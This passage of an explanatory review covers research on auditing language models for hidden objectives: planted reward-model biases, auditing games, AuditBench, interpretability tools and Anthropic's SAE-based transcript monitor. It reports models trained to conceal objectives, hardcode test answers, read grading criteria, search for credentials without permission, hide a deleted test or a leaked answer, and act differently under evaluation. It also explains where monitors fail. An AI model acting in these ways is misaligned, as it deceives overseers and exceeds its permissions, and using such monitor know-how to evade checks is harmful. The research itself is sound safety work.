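1. They invented 52 biases of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly prefer recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and mark down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote documents that present these biases as facts from an invented Oxford study, in formats such as paper abstracts and company memos. The researchers then continued Claude's training on the documents.
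2. They trained Claude to exploit 47 of the biases, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those biases.
3. They trained it to hide what it was doing. One of the 47 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included attempts to make the model confess.

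The five remaining biases tested whether Claude had learned more than 47 separate habits, and it exploited them more often as training went on. It also adopted new biases described in its prompt, more readily when they were attributed to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the documents showed much less of this behaviour. Marks and colleagues concluded that all 52 behaviours came from one objective, doing whatever reward models supposedly rate highly.

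### Four teams

The auditing teams knew nothing about the biases. After an open-ended investigation, they had to explain why the model ends poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. Adding this verse is one of five behaviours the model had not been trained to exhibit. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to known biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

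Three teams received the model's weights and training data. The data included 4.5 million sequences of pre-training text, of which about 450 (0.01%) came from the planted documents, as well as about 70,000 examples from fine-tuning and 10,000 from reinforcement learning. A fourth team, of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the answer | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
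|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | One SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and interrogation | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Interrogation, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | No correct answer | 14+ | 70+ |

The times for the three winners show how long they took to discover the planted documents. After that, they could easily get the full list of biases by searching the data or asking the model about the Oxford study.

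The fastest team used SAEs, but the other SAE team needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without SAEs. The two SAE results are not independent, because Marks and colleagues had planned a single SAE team. On the first day, one member of that team found the documents in 1.5 hours, and the organisers split the team so that the rest could continue. The two SAE times, 1.5 and 11 hours, therefore come from the quickest auditor in one group and the rest of the same group.

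Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for instance when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each odd behaviour directly. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only queried the model, so access to the data is the most likely reason it succeeded and team 4 did not.

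### From one feature to the planted documents

Team 1's auditor knew only that the instructions spoke of potentially concerning behaviours. The search went as follows:

1. The auditor wrote sentences on this theme and ran the model on them. The second was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."
2. The auditor took the activation at the full stop and sorted the SAE features by strength.
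3. For each feature, the auditor read the training texts on which it was most active. After almost 200 features came one whose texts discussed the biases of reward models.
4. These texts were planted documents. The organisers had packed several of them into each sequence, so finding one immediately revealed others.

The auditor would have found the same feature sooner by choosing the word "behaviors" instead of the full stop, because the feature ranked much higher there.

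The feature was useful because it led to particular documents. It could do so because the teams had trained their SAEs on the supplied data, including the planted documents, and looked up each feature's strongest examples in the same data. An SAE trained on other data might not have had this feature, and examples drawn from that data would not have included the documents.

Team 2 took a longer route. It first chatted with the model and listed strange behaviours, then found a feature that fired when an answer abruptly changed course, for example to recommend a film. The team next examined features with similar directions. One of them led to 44 fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had left private notes by mistake, and these gave the team ideas for questioning the model. Finally, the team wrote a prompt listing the behaviours it had found. The eighth most active feature on that prompt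 was about reward-model biases.

Team 3 questioned the model in ways that sometimes drew out information it normally withheld. Mentions of reward models and an Oxford study recurred in hundreds of samples, which made them obvious terms to search for in the data. The team reached the documents slightly earlier by an accident of the set-up, because the language model that wrote them had reused the same invented names. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would have succeeded anyway.

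### Comparing the SAE with a text search

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the model's objective. They tried two ways of searching the training data, two kinds of interrogation, adding random noise to the activations, and three ways of choosing which SAE features to read. With added noise, fewer than 1% of the model's answers revealed its objective. Both kinds of interrogation worked better, although one may stop working as models get better at hiding information.

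The most important comparison was with semantic search, in which a small language model turns every training document and a query into vectors, and the auditor reads the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. When the query was team 1's sentence, a planted document ranked 20th, so a search that takes little compute could have replaced the SAE in the fastest solution.

The search never uses the audited model, so it can't expose knowledge hidden there. The feature that seemed to expose such knowledge may therefore have responded only to a shared topic, since Team 1's sentence and the planted documents both discuss AI systems that behave badly.

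The search fails when the auditor starts from an example of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an omelette recipe to which the model has added chocolate. Searching with the recipe as the query returns other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model biases. In the full paper, one such feature ranked 18th of a million by activity when the model needlessly gave the atomic number of gold in an answer about wedding rings. It ranked 51st on a poem that ended with a verse about itself. Both ranks are high enough for an auditor to reach by reading down the list of feature labels, although neither text obviously resembles a document about reward models. This is the study's best evidence that an SAE can reveal a connection that exists only in the model.

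A second technique needs no suspicious example. Marks and colleagues looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where they suspected the model stores information about its own role. Across 100 ordinary conversations, 83 features were active at this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model biases. But the researchers thought to look there only after noticing one of these features at the marker, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

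Auditors can also use SAE features to test what causes a behavior, which a text search can't do. Marks and colleagues steered the model with each feature in turn and measured how the probability of an odd completion changed. The reward-model features had large effects, but for some biases the effect had the wrong sign, so strengthening the feature made the biased answer less likely. The technique found the right features only when the researchers ignored the sign and used a large steering strength. They don't know whether the same settings would work on another model, and a blind auditor would have had to guess them.

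The follow-up also used SAEs trained only on the pre-training text, including the planted documents. These SAEs had clearer features for reward-model biases than the teams' SAEs, whose training data included a small share of chat data.

Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help with audits in principle, but that only more blind tests could show whether it does in practice. The results of four teams, which differed in size and skills and had some luck, can't establish which tools are best. The conclusion is also limited because the documents state the hidden objective outright, which gave the teams something to search for and probably made it easier for the SAE to learn a feature for the objective. A fault that emerges from millions of ordinary examples may have no such document.

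The teams had no known property to train a linear probe on, and none of the winning approaches used one. In an open-ended audit, the main alternatives to an SAE are therefore searching the data and questioning the model.

### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh, so researchers can run the same audit many times with different tools. Anthropic first did this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Its investigator agent could chat with a model, search the training data and inspect SAE features. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model.

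The investigator solved the original auditing game in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The extra attempts alone could explain much of that improvement. If each run has a 13% chance of success, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, although someone would still have to recognise which run was right.

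Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. It had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on new cases. Agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that doesn't help an agent could still help a person.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking a solution to an impossible programming problem by hardcoding the answers to its tests.

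To plant each behaviour, they trained one model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and another on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained two versions of each model not to confess. Both versions learned from examples of answers that reveal nothing, and the stricter one was also penalised for confessing. The 14 behaviours gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every set-up 16 times on every model. Allowing ten guesses makes the task easier than a real audit, where someone would have to investigate every wrong guess.

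The SAE tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. It ran the audited model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. Generic prompts may not activate the features behind a behaviour that appears only in special situations.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
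|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three special ways of querying the model, with inputs written by a helper model | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| The same three, with inputs written by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that stages test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into word predictions, provided little benefit on any type of model. The best internal tools were a form of steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Each beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The steering direction came from subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, which doesn't require a dictionary.

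On average, the five internal tools helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training. The tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models trained on demonstrations and given the same secrecy training, both rates were about 34%. After the stricter secrecy training, the internal tools did worse than conversation alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the demonstration-trained models.

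The SAE did make a clear difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE tool listed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the SAE had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance in just under 1% of such comparisons. But the researchers picked this example from 56 models, and other tools did better on it. Activation oracles led to success in 14 runs, and two of the querying tools with a helper model each did so in 15.

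### Why agents make poor use of their tools

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and describe three causes.

Agents often don't use their tools enough. One of the special querying methods makes the model continue a plain text, and agents that had this method never tried it in two thirds of their runs. The method reliably exposed one group of behaviours when a helper model wrote the inputs, but agents working with it on their own succeeded on that group about 15% of the time.

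Tools can also distract agents. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and agents then pursued these false leads. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with transcripts used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation.

The third cause matters most for SAEs. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the SAE tool listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That feature is closely related to the fault, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. A feature label gives a topic, so the auditor still has to guess what the model does wrong within that topic.

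Better agents may narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. The low SAE scores are partly due to the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's leading models. But the same agent successfully used activation oracles on the regulation model, and these give their results in sentences, so the form of the output seems to matter as well as the agent's skill.

### Natural language autoencoders

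Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

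L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the same loss as in a TopK SAE, with a piece of text in place of the list of active features.

If both copies start training unchanged, V produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have another model summarize the text leading up to each activation. They train V to produce these summaries and R to predict the activations from them. At this stage, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards V for descriptions from which R can rebuild the activation well, and this raises the figure to 60% to 80%.

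The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the name of a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the input text, because there was no known answer to compare with claims about the model's reasoning.

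Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to agents playing the original auditing game. The agents from 2025 had succeeded with an SAE trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on text without them. This suggested that the SAE might mainly be a complicated way to search the documents. The team therefore trained a new SAE and an NLA on general text only.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias. It did not reliably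 help the agents, whether or not they had the training data.

The comparison slightly favors V because V started as a copy of the model with the planted fault, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. An SAE does not start with that knowledge. V could therefore have recalled the Oxford study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. The auditor would still have learned about the study, but the description would not prove that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that V infers more than the activation contains.

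The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. The researchers knew which layer to examine from earlier work on this model, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't. They had also adjusted the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, although they applied the same rules to every tool.

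Access to the planted documents could make the NLA unnecessary. Agents with only the pre-training data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA did not help them. Agents that also had the fine-tuning data did worse because they expected the fault to come from fine-tuning and mostly searched there, and the NLA did help these agents.

NLAs need a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning alone, and each activation it describes requires about 500 tokens of text. Anthropic uses NLAs on selected passages in its checks before releasing models, but running them on every token of a long transcript is impractical, while an SAE or a probe can run on every token with little compute.

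### Comparing a new model with known ones

Usually an auditor needs a new dictionary for every model, and the dictionary alone doesn't show which features are unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, address both problems by training one dictionary on several models together. To audit a new model, they run it and the reference models on the same text. The shared encoder turns the reference models' activations into feature strengths z. They then fit only a new decoder D, which predicts the new model's activation h from z. The leftover is

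r = h − D z

A second, smaller SAE learns features from r, the part the shared dictionary could not reconstruct, so these features may be specific to the new model.

Wu and Che worked with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one atlas from four of them to audit Mistral, and another to audit Qwen 2.5. In each audited model, they planted three objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand. In all six runs, three for each model, the leftover dictionary ranked a feature for the planted objective first. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, and neither ranked such a feature first. Intervening on the leftover features stopped the planted behaviour completely in both models.

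This is promising, but the audit wasn't blind, and an unusual topic such as an invented brand is probably easier to find than a subtle motive. The atlas also left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, so most of what its second dictionary captures may be harmless differences between models.

Wu and Che also report something in Qwen that nobody had planted. The leftover dictionary contained a group of features for political language that justifies emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. Steering with these features changed how often Qwen refused political questions or framed answers in terms of law and order, but didn't affect its answers to 100 unrelated prompts. They stress that the finding is relative to the four reference models. It doesn't show that Qwen's framing is wrong or that its developers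 intended it.

An independent researcher compared answers from a single model in a small forum study, using an open copy of Anthropic's planted-fault model built on Llama 3.3 70B. The study used 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with one answer in each pair concealing the model's objective and the other confessing it. Of 65,536 features, 43 differed significantly between the two kinds of answer after correction for the number of tests. One responded to stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another to compliments at the start of an answer. These features may detect evasive wording rather than concealment. The compliment feature still differed by half as much when the original Llama, which has no objective to hide, processed the same texts. The study included no interventions, so it can't show whether any of the features help the model conceal its objective.

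### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults let researchers count how often an audit misses something, which nobody can do for a model in ordinary use. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. In AuditBench, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter kind, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which training recipe, if any, resembles how a future model would acquire a fault, and they recommend testing tools on models made with many different recipes.

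Tests on planted faults could overstate or understate how well SAEs work. Planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. But a dictionary trained before the fault was planted may have no feature for an invented concept. A natural fault may build on something common in pre-training text, as the toxic persona in GPT-4o did, and a general dictionary is more likely to have a feature for that.

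The auditing game and AuditBench also can't measure false alarms on healthy models, since every model in them has a fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included healthy models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

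Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Their system searches a model's ordinary answers for something unexpected, such as a strange coding mistake, and edits the prompt to find its cause. For each edit, it samples 30 new answers and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The researchers then showed another agent the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle, all of which had helped in earlier tests with planted faults.

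None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held across two audited models, three families of predicting agents and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but these were mostly visible in the transcript already. The tools almost never indicated that the first caused the second.

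Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated misbehaviour might have clearer internal signs. Their test was also about finding the cause of a known behaviour, whereas an auditor may only want a hint that the model is concealing something. They still recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive. An auditor who can isolate the suspected cause in the prompt can test it by editing the prompt and sampling new answers, without access to the model's activations.

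## What AI laboratories report from use on their own models

Most audits with a known answer use models that researchers have deliberately damaged. AI companies also look for natural faults in models they are preparing for use, and some have published their findings from SAE features. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic offered this model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

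In these developers' accounts, Anthropic chose which episodes to describe, and many involved early versions of the model that misbehaved more than the final one. Nobody knows how many faults the tools missed. The accounts can show that a tool helped at least once, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

### Searching training transcripts for warning signs

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a very large number of tasks, far more than people can read through. Anthropic used an SAE to choose which transcripts deserved attention. It trained the SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and then took these steps:

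1. The researchers listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test).
2. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts for the concepts, and the researchers used these to find the matching SAE features. They added other features that they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
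3. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached anywhere in each transcript.
4. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a reference collection that shows which values are normal.
5. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character.
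6. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

In symbols, the monitor flags transcript x for feature i if

max over t of fᵢ(hₜ) ≥ qᵢ

where hₜ is the activation at token t and qᵢ is the value that 99% of the calibration transcripts stay below.

The card doesn't report how many transcripts or features were involved, but an invented example shows the effect of such a threshold. Suppose researchers sample 100,000 transcripts that resemble the calibration set. Each feature then flags about 1,000 of them. With 50 features that fire independently, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, of all transcripts get at least one flag. If only 10 of the 100,000 contain serious deception and the deception feature catches every one, the other 990 of its 1,000 flags are still false alarms. Whether people can use the method therefore depends on steps 5 and 6, which rely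 heavily on a language model reading text. If the model dismisses a cluster by mistake, no person sees those transcripts. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happens.

The threshold is also more likely to flag long transcripts, because they have more chances to produce a high maximum. If harmless tokens exceed qᵢ once in a million, the threshold flags about 1% of transcripts with 10,000 tokens by chance, but 9.5% of those with 100,000. The calibration transcripts therefore need to be about as long as the ones under review. A percentile threshold can also miss most cases of a common fault. If 5% of the calibration transcripts contain the fault, even a perfect feature flags only the strongest fifth of similar cases.

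Anthropic describes three of the episodes it found this way. In one, the model searched the computer's files to learn how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation fired during the search. In another, the model was supposed to work in a web browser, but it decided its tools weren't enough and found an indirect way to run commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security fired.

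In the remaining episode, a training task required the model to delete some files, but the developers had accidentally left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired as the model considered emptying them. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried about rewarding it. If the model represents the workaround as wrong, training on it could teach a general habit of ignoring restrictions, much as training on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment.

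In all three cases, the transcript already showed what the model had done. The features helped pick these transcripts out of a large collection, which a language model reading the text might also have done. Anthropic doesn't compare the features with that approach or with linear probes, although its method starts from chosen concepts and contrasting examples, which are what a probe needs. In the tests on labelled data, probes usually did better under those conditions. An SAE has the advantage that an investigator can add a feature she noticed in one transcript and search for it in all the others without collecting examples.

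Anthropic sometimes fixed problems the monitor revealed, but never rewarded or penalised the model for the features' activity. This restraint matters because a model trained directly against a monitor could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

### Features in individual investigations

Anthropic also used SAE features to study episodes it already knew about. In some of these investigations it chose the features by attribution, as OpenAI did in its case studies. It compared the features with the output of an *activation verbalizer*, the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns an activation into text.

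In one session, a user asked for a digitally signed bug fix, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. After the user objected that it had managed this before, the model began looking for credentials in places it had no permission to search. A feature for security risks and data leaks fired when the search began and grew stronger as the search escalated. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method also fired, as did one that normally responds to words like "jackpot". Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. The tools gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as risky, but not that it represented them as wrong.

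Another case shows how easy it is to read too much into a feature label. A safety classifier had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired, although the text mentioned none of these things. An investigator with only the labels might have concluded that the model was knowingly doing wrong, but the verbalizer's descriptions presented the plan as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

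Anthropic also draws conclusions from features that are inactive. In one episode, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer, which it submitted without disclosing that it had seen it. It also widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the broad search was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active only after the answer appeared.

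That inference is weaker than it looks. A missing feature isn't strong evidence of innocence, because the dictionary may lack a feature for the relevant thought. Anthropic reports such a gap in another episode, in which the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken and didn't mention the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, while the SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none about graders. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. The task's instructions mentioned rewards, so it is plausible that the model represented a grader. But verbalizers can invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether the information about a grader affected what the model did.

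### Why strengthening an "unsafe" feature can prevent unsafe acts

In the session with the missing credentials, Anthropic found that both weakening and strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the unauthorised search. When the feature was weakened, the model worked on the task by ordinary means without considering such a search. When it was strengthened, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. These refusals occurred at steering strengths well below those that make a model's text incoherent, so the steering had not merely broken the model.

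In some other situations, moderately strengthening the feature made the bad action more common, and only stronger steering made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the content of the action and the idea that it is bad, so a small increase makes the action more salient, and the model refuses only when the increase is large.

Two opposing effects are enough to produce this pattern. Let c be the probability that the model considers the action, and r the probability that it refuses after considering it. It then carries out the action with probability

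P = c(1 − r)

With invented values, the result is:

| Change to the feature | c | r | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately strengthened | 80% | 30% | 56% |
| Greatly strengthened | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

A researcher who tested only moderate strengthening would conclude that the feature causes the action, but testing only the greatest strength would suggest that it prevents the action. Permanently removing the feature might also remove the model's ability to recognise and refuse a dangerous request.

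As further support, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Their cosine similarity with the feature was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so 0.13 is unlikely to be chance and the negative connotation may be real. But an emotion direction with this similarity accounts for only 0.13², or about 1.7%, of the feature direction's squared length.

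The dual effect also complicates monitoring, because a very high maximum activation might come from a model that is about to refuse. How often this happens is unclear. Steering adds the direction at every token, whereas a feature usually fires on only some of them, so steering strengths can't be compared directly with natural activation strengths.

### Simpler directions and destructive actions

Anthropic's study of destructive actions comes closer to comparing SAE features with directions that don't need a dictionary. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had, without permission, done something hard to reverse, such as deleting files. They cut off each transcript just before the action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering.

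They tested a large set of directions. Some were SAE features, chosen because their interpretations seemed relevant. Others were *emotion vectors*, which come from contrasting the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions, and *persona vectors*, which come from contrasting its activations when it plays different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

- Positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often.
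- Negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made it deliberate more and act destructively less often.
- Careful personalities such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the same effect as the negative emotions.

The pattern also appeared without steering. Activity along the positive emotion vectors was higher just before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think, and activity along the other two groups was lower. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it hesitate and notice the risks.

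All three groups consist of emotion and persona vectors, which are differences between averages. This fits the AxBench result that difference-in-means steers better than SAE features. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the researchers chose the SAE features by judgement and did not give each method the same data. But it shows a developer finding causes of a naturally occurring fault in its own model with directions that take little compute. Simple directions can also produce unexpected findings if researchers test enough of them, since few people would have thought to look for a "relaxed" direction when investigating deleted files.

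### What changed during training

Developers also want to know which part of training caused a fault. Anthropic took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the original pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted beyond the user's request more often than the pretrained model, but it was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier part of a transcript may already contain subtle misbehaviour, which a pretrained model tends to continue.

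The researchers then looked for features that would explain these changes, with little success. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during training, so a rise in its activity did not have a fixed meaning. They also found no clear relation between how strongly a feature affected the behaviour and how much its activity had changed.

Wang and colleagues linked emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to the "toxic persona" feature, but they studied the model after only brief training on one kind of bad example. Mythos Preview had long training on many kinds of task, which could change many features at once and how later layers use them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expected broader training to make activation differences a poorer guide to causes, and Anthropic's difficulty fits that prediction.

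In some cases a text search worked better. Anthropic searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour. It concluded that at least some of the changes came from these examples rather than from a general shift inside the model. In the auditing game, a search of the training data also led to the planted documents. Such a search is an obvious first step for a developer with access to the data, but it works less well when the harmful examples and the resulting behaviour share no words.

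### Measuring evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how this affected Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this simple form of steering.

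Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview with the activation verbalizer and a contrastive probe. The probe was a difference-in-means direction between prompts that describe a situation as a test and prompts that describe the same situation without calling it a test. The researchers removed test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then applied the verbalizer at the marker that opens each of the model's turns.

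The model showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, it didn't mention the test in its answer or written reasoning. As a control, the researchers examined 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, where only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness. The difference suggests that the verbalizer detects something real, though Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

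The probe gave noisy results that correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Both tools flagged all four of the examples Anthropic published, which makes each example more convincing but doesn't explain the many cases where the tools disagreed. Without a known answer to check against, nobody can say which tool was right more often.

To test whether evaluation awareness affected behaviour, the researchers subtracted three contrastive directions from an early version of the model. The directions represented recognising a test, sensing that someone is monitoring the output, and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Random directions had smaller effects. The transcript monitor's list included SAE features for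 evaluation awareness, but the main measurements and interventions did not depend on them.

### Features for whole turns

An SAE produces a separate list of active features for every token, so a single transcript can be hard to review. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these concern syntax or wording and are unrelated to safety.

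A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to shorten the list with *turn-averaged SAEs*. A turn is one complete message from the user or the model. For a turn with n tokens, the method computes the average activation

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

and trains an SAE to reconstruct h̄ instead of the separate activations. If 100 features are active at a time, an ordinary SAE produces 50,000 feature activations for a turn of 500 tokens, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 100.

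The researchers trained an ordinary SAE and a turn-averaged SAE on conversations processed by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. One example was a puzzle that asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The answer in the transcript was 95, but the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems. The turn-averaged SAE's strongest feature responded to wrong answers in number puzzles, which is much more useful for finding faults. The improvement held for turns 150 times longer than the average turn in the training data.

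Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both SAEs on two tests. In the discrimination test, it used the features to pick the right turn from ten. It was correct 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary features, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary features have an advantage on this test because they often identify particular words in the text. In the coverage test, Claude judged which set of features described a turn more completely and chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

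The coverage result is promising for auditing, but it measures which of two descriptions a language model prefers, not whether auditors find more faults. Averaging can also hide brief events. If a direction has strength 10 at one token of a 500-token turn and zero elsewhere, its average strength is 0.02, and the SAE may well fail to capture it. The transcript monitor for Mythos Preview uses the maximum, so it would keep the full value of 10. Turn-averaged features therefore suit qualities that persist through a message, such as a wrong answer or a hostile tone, better than a single suspicious step in a long piece of work.

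### From Claude Opus 4.6 to autumn 2026

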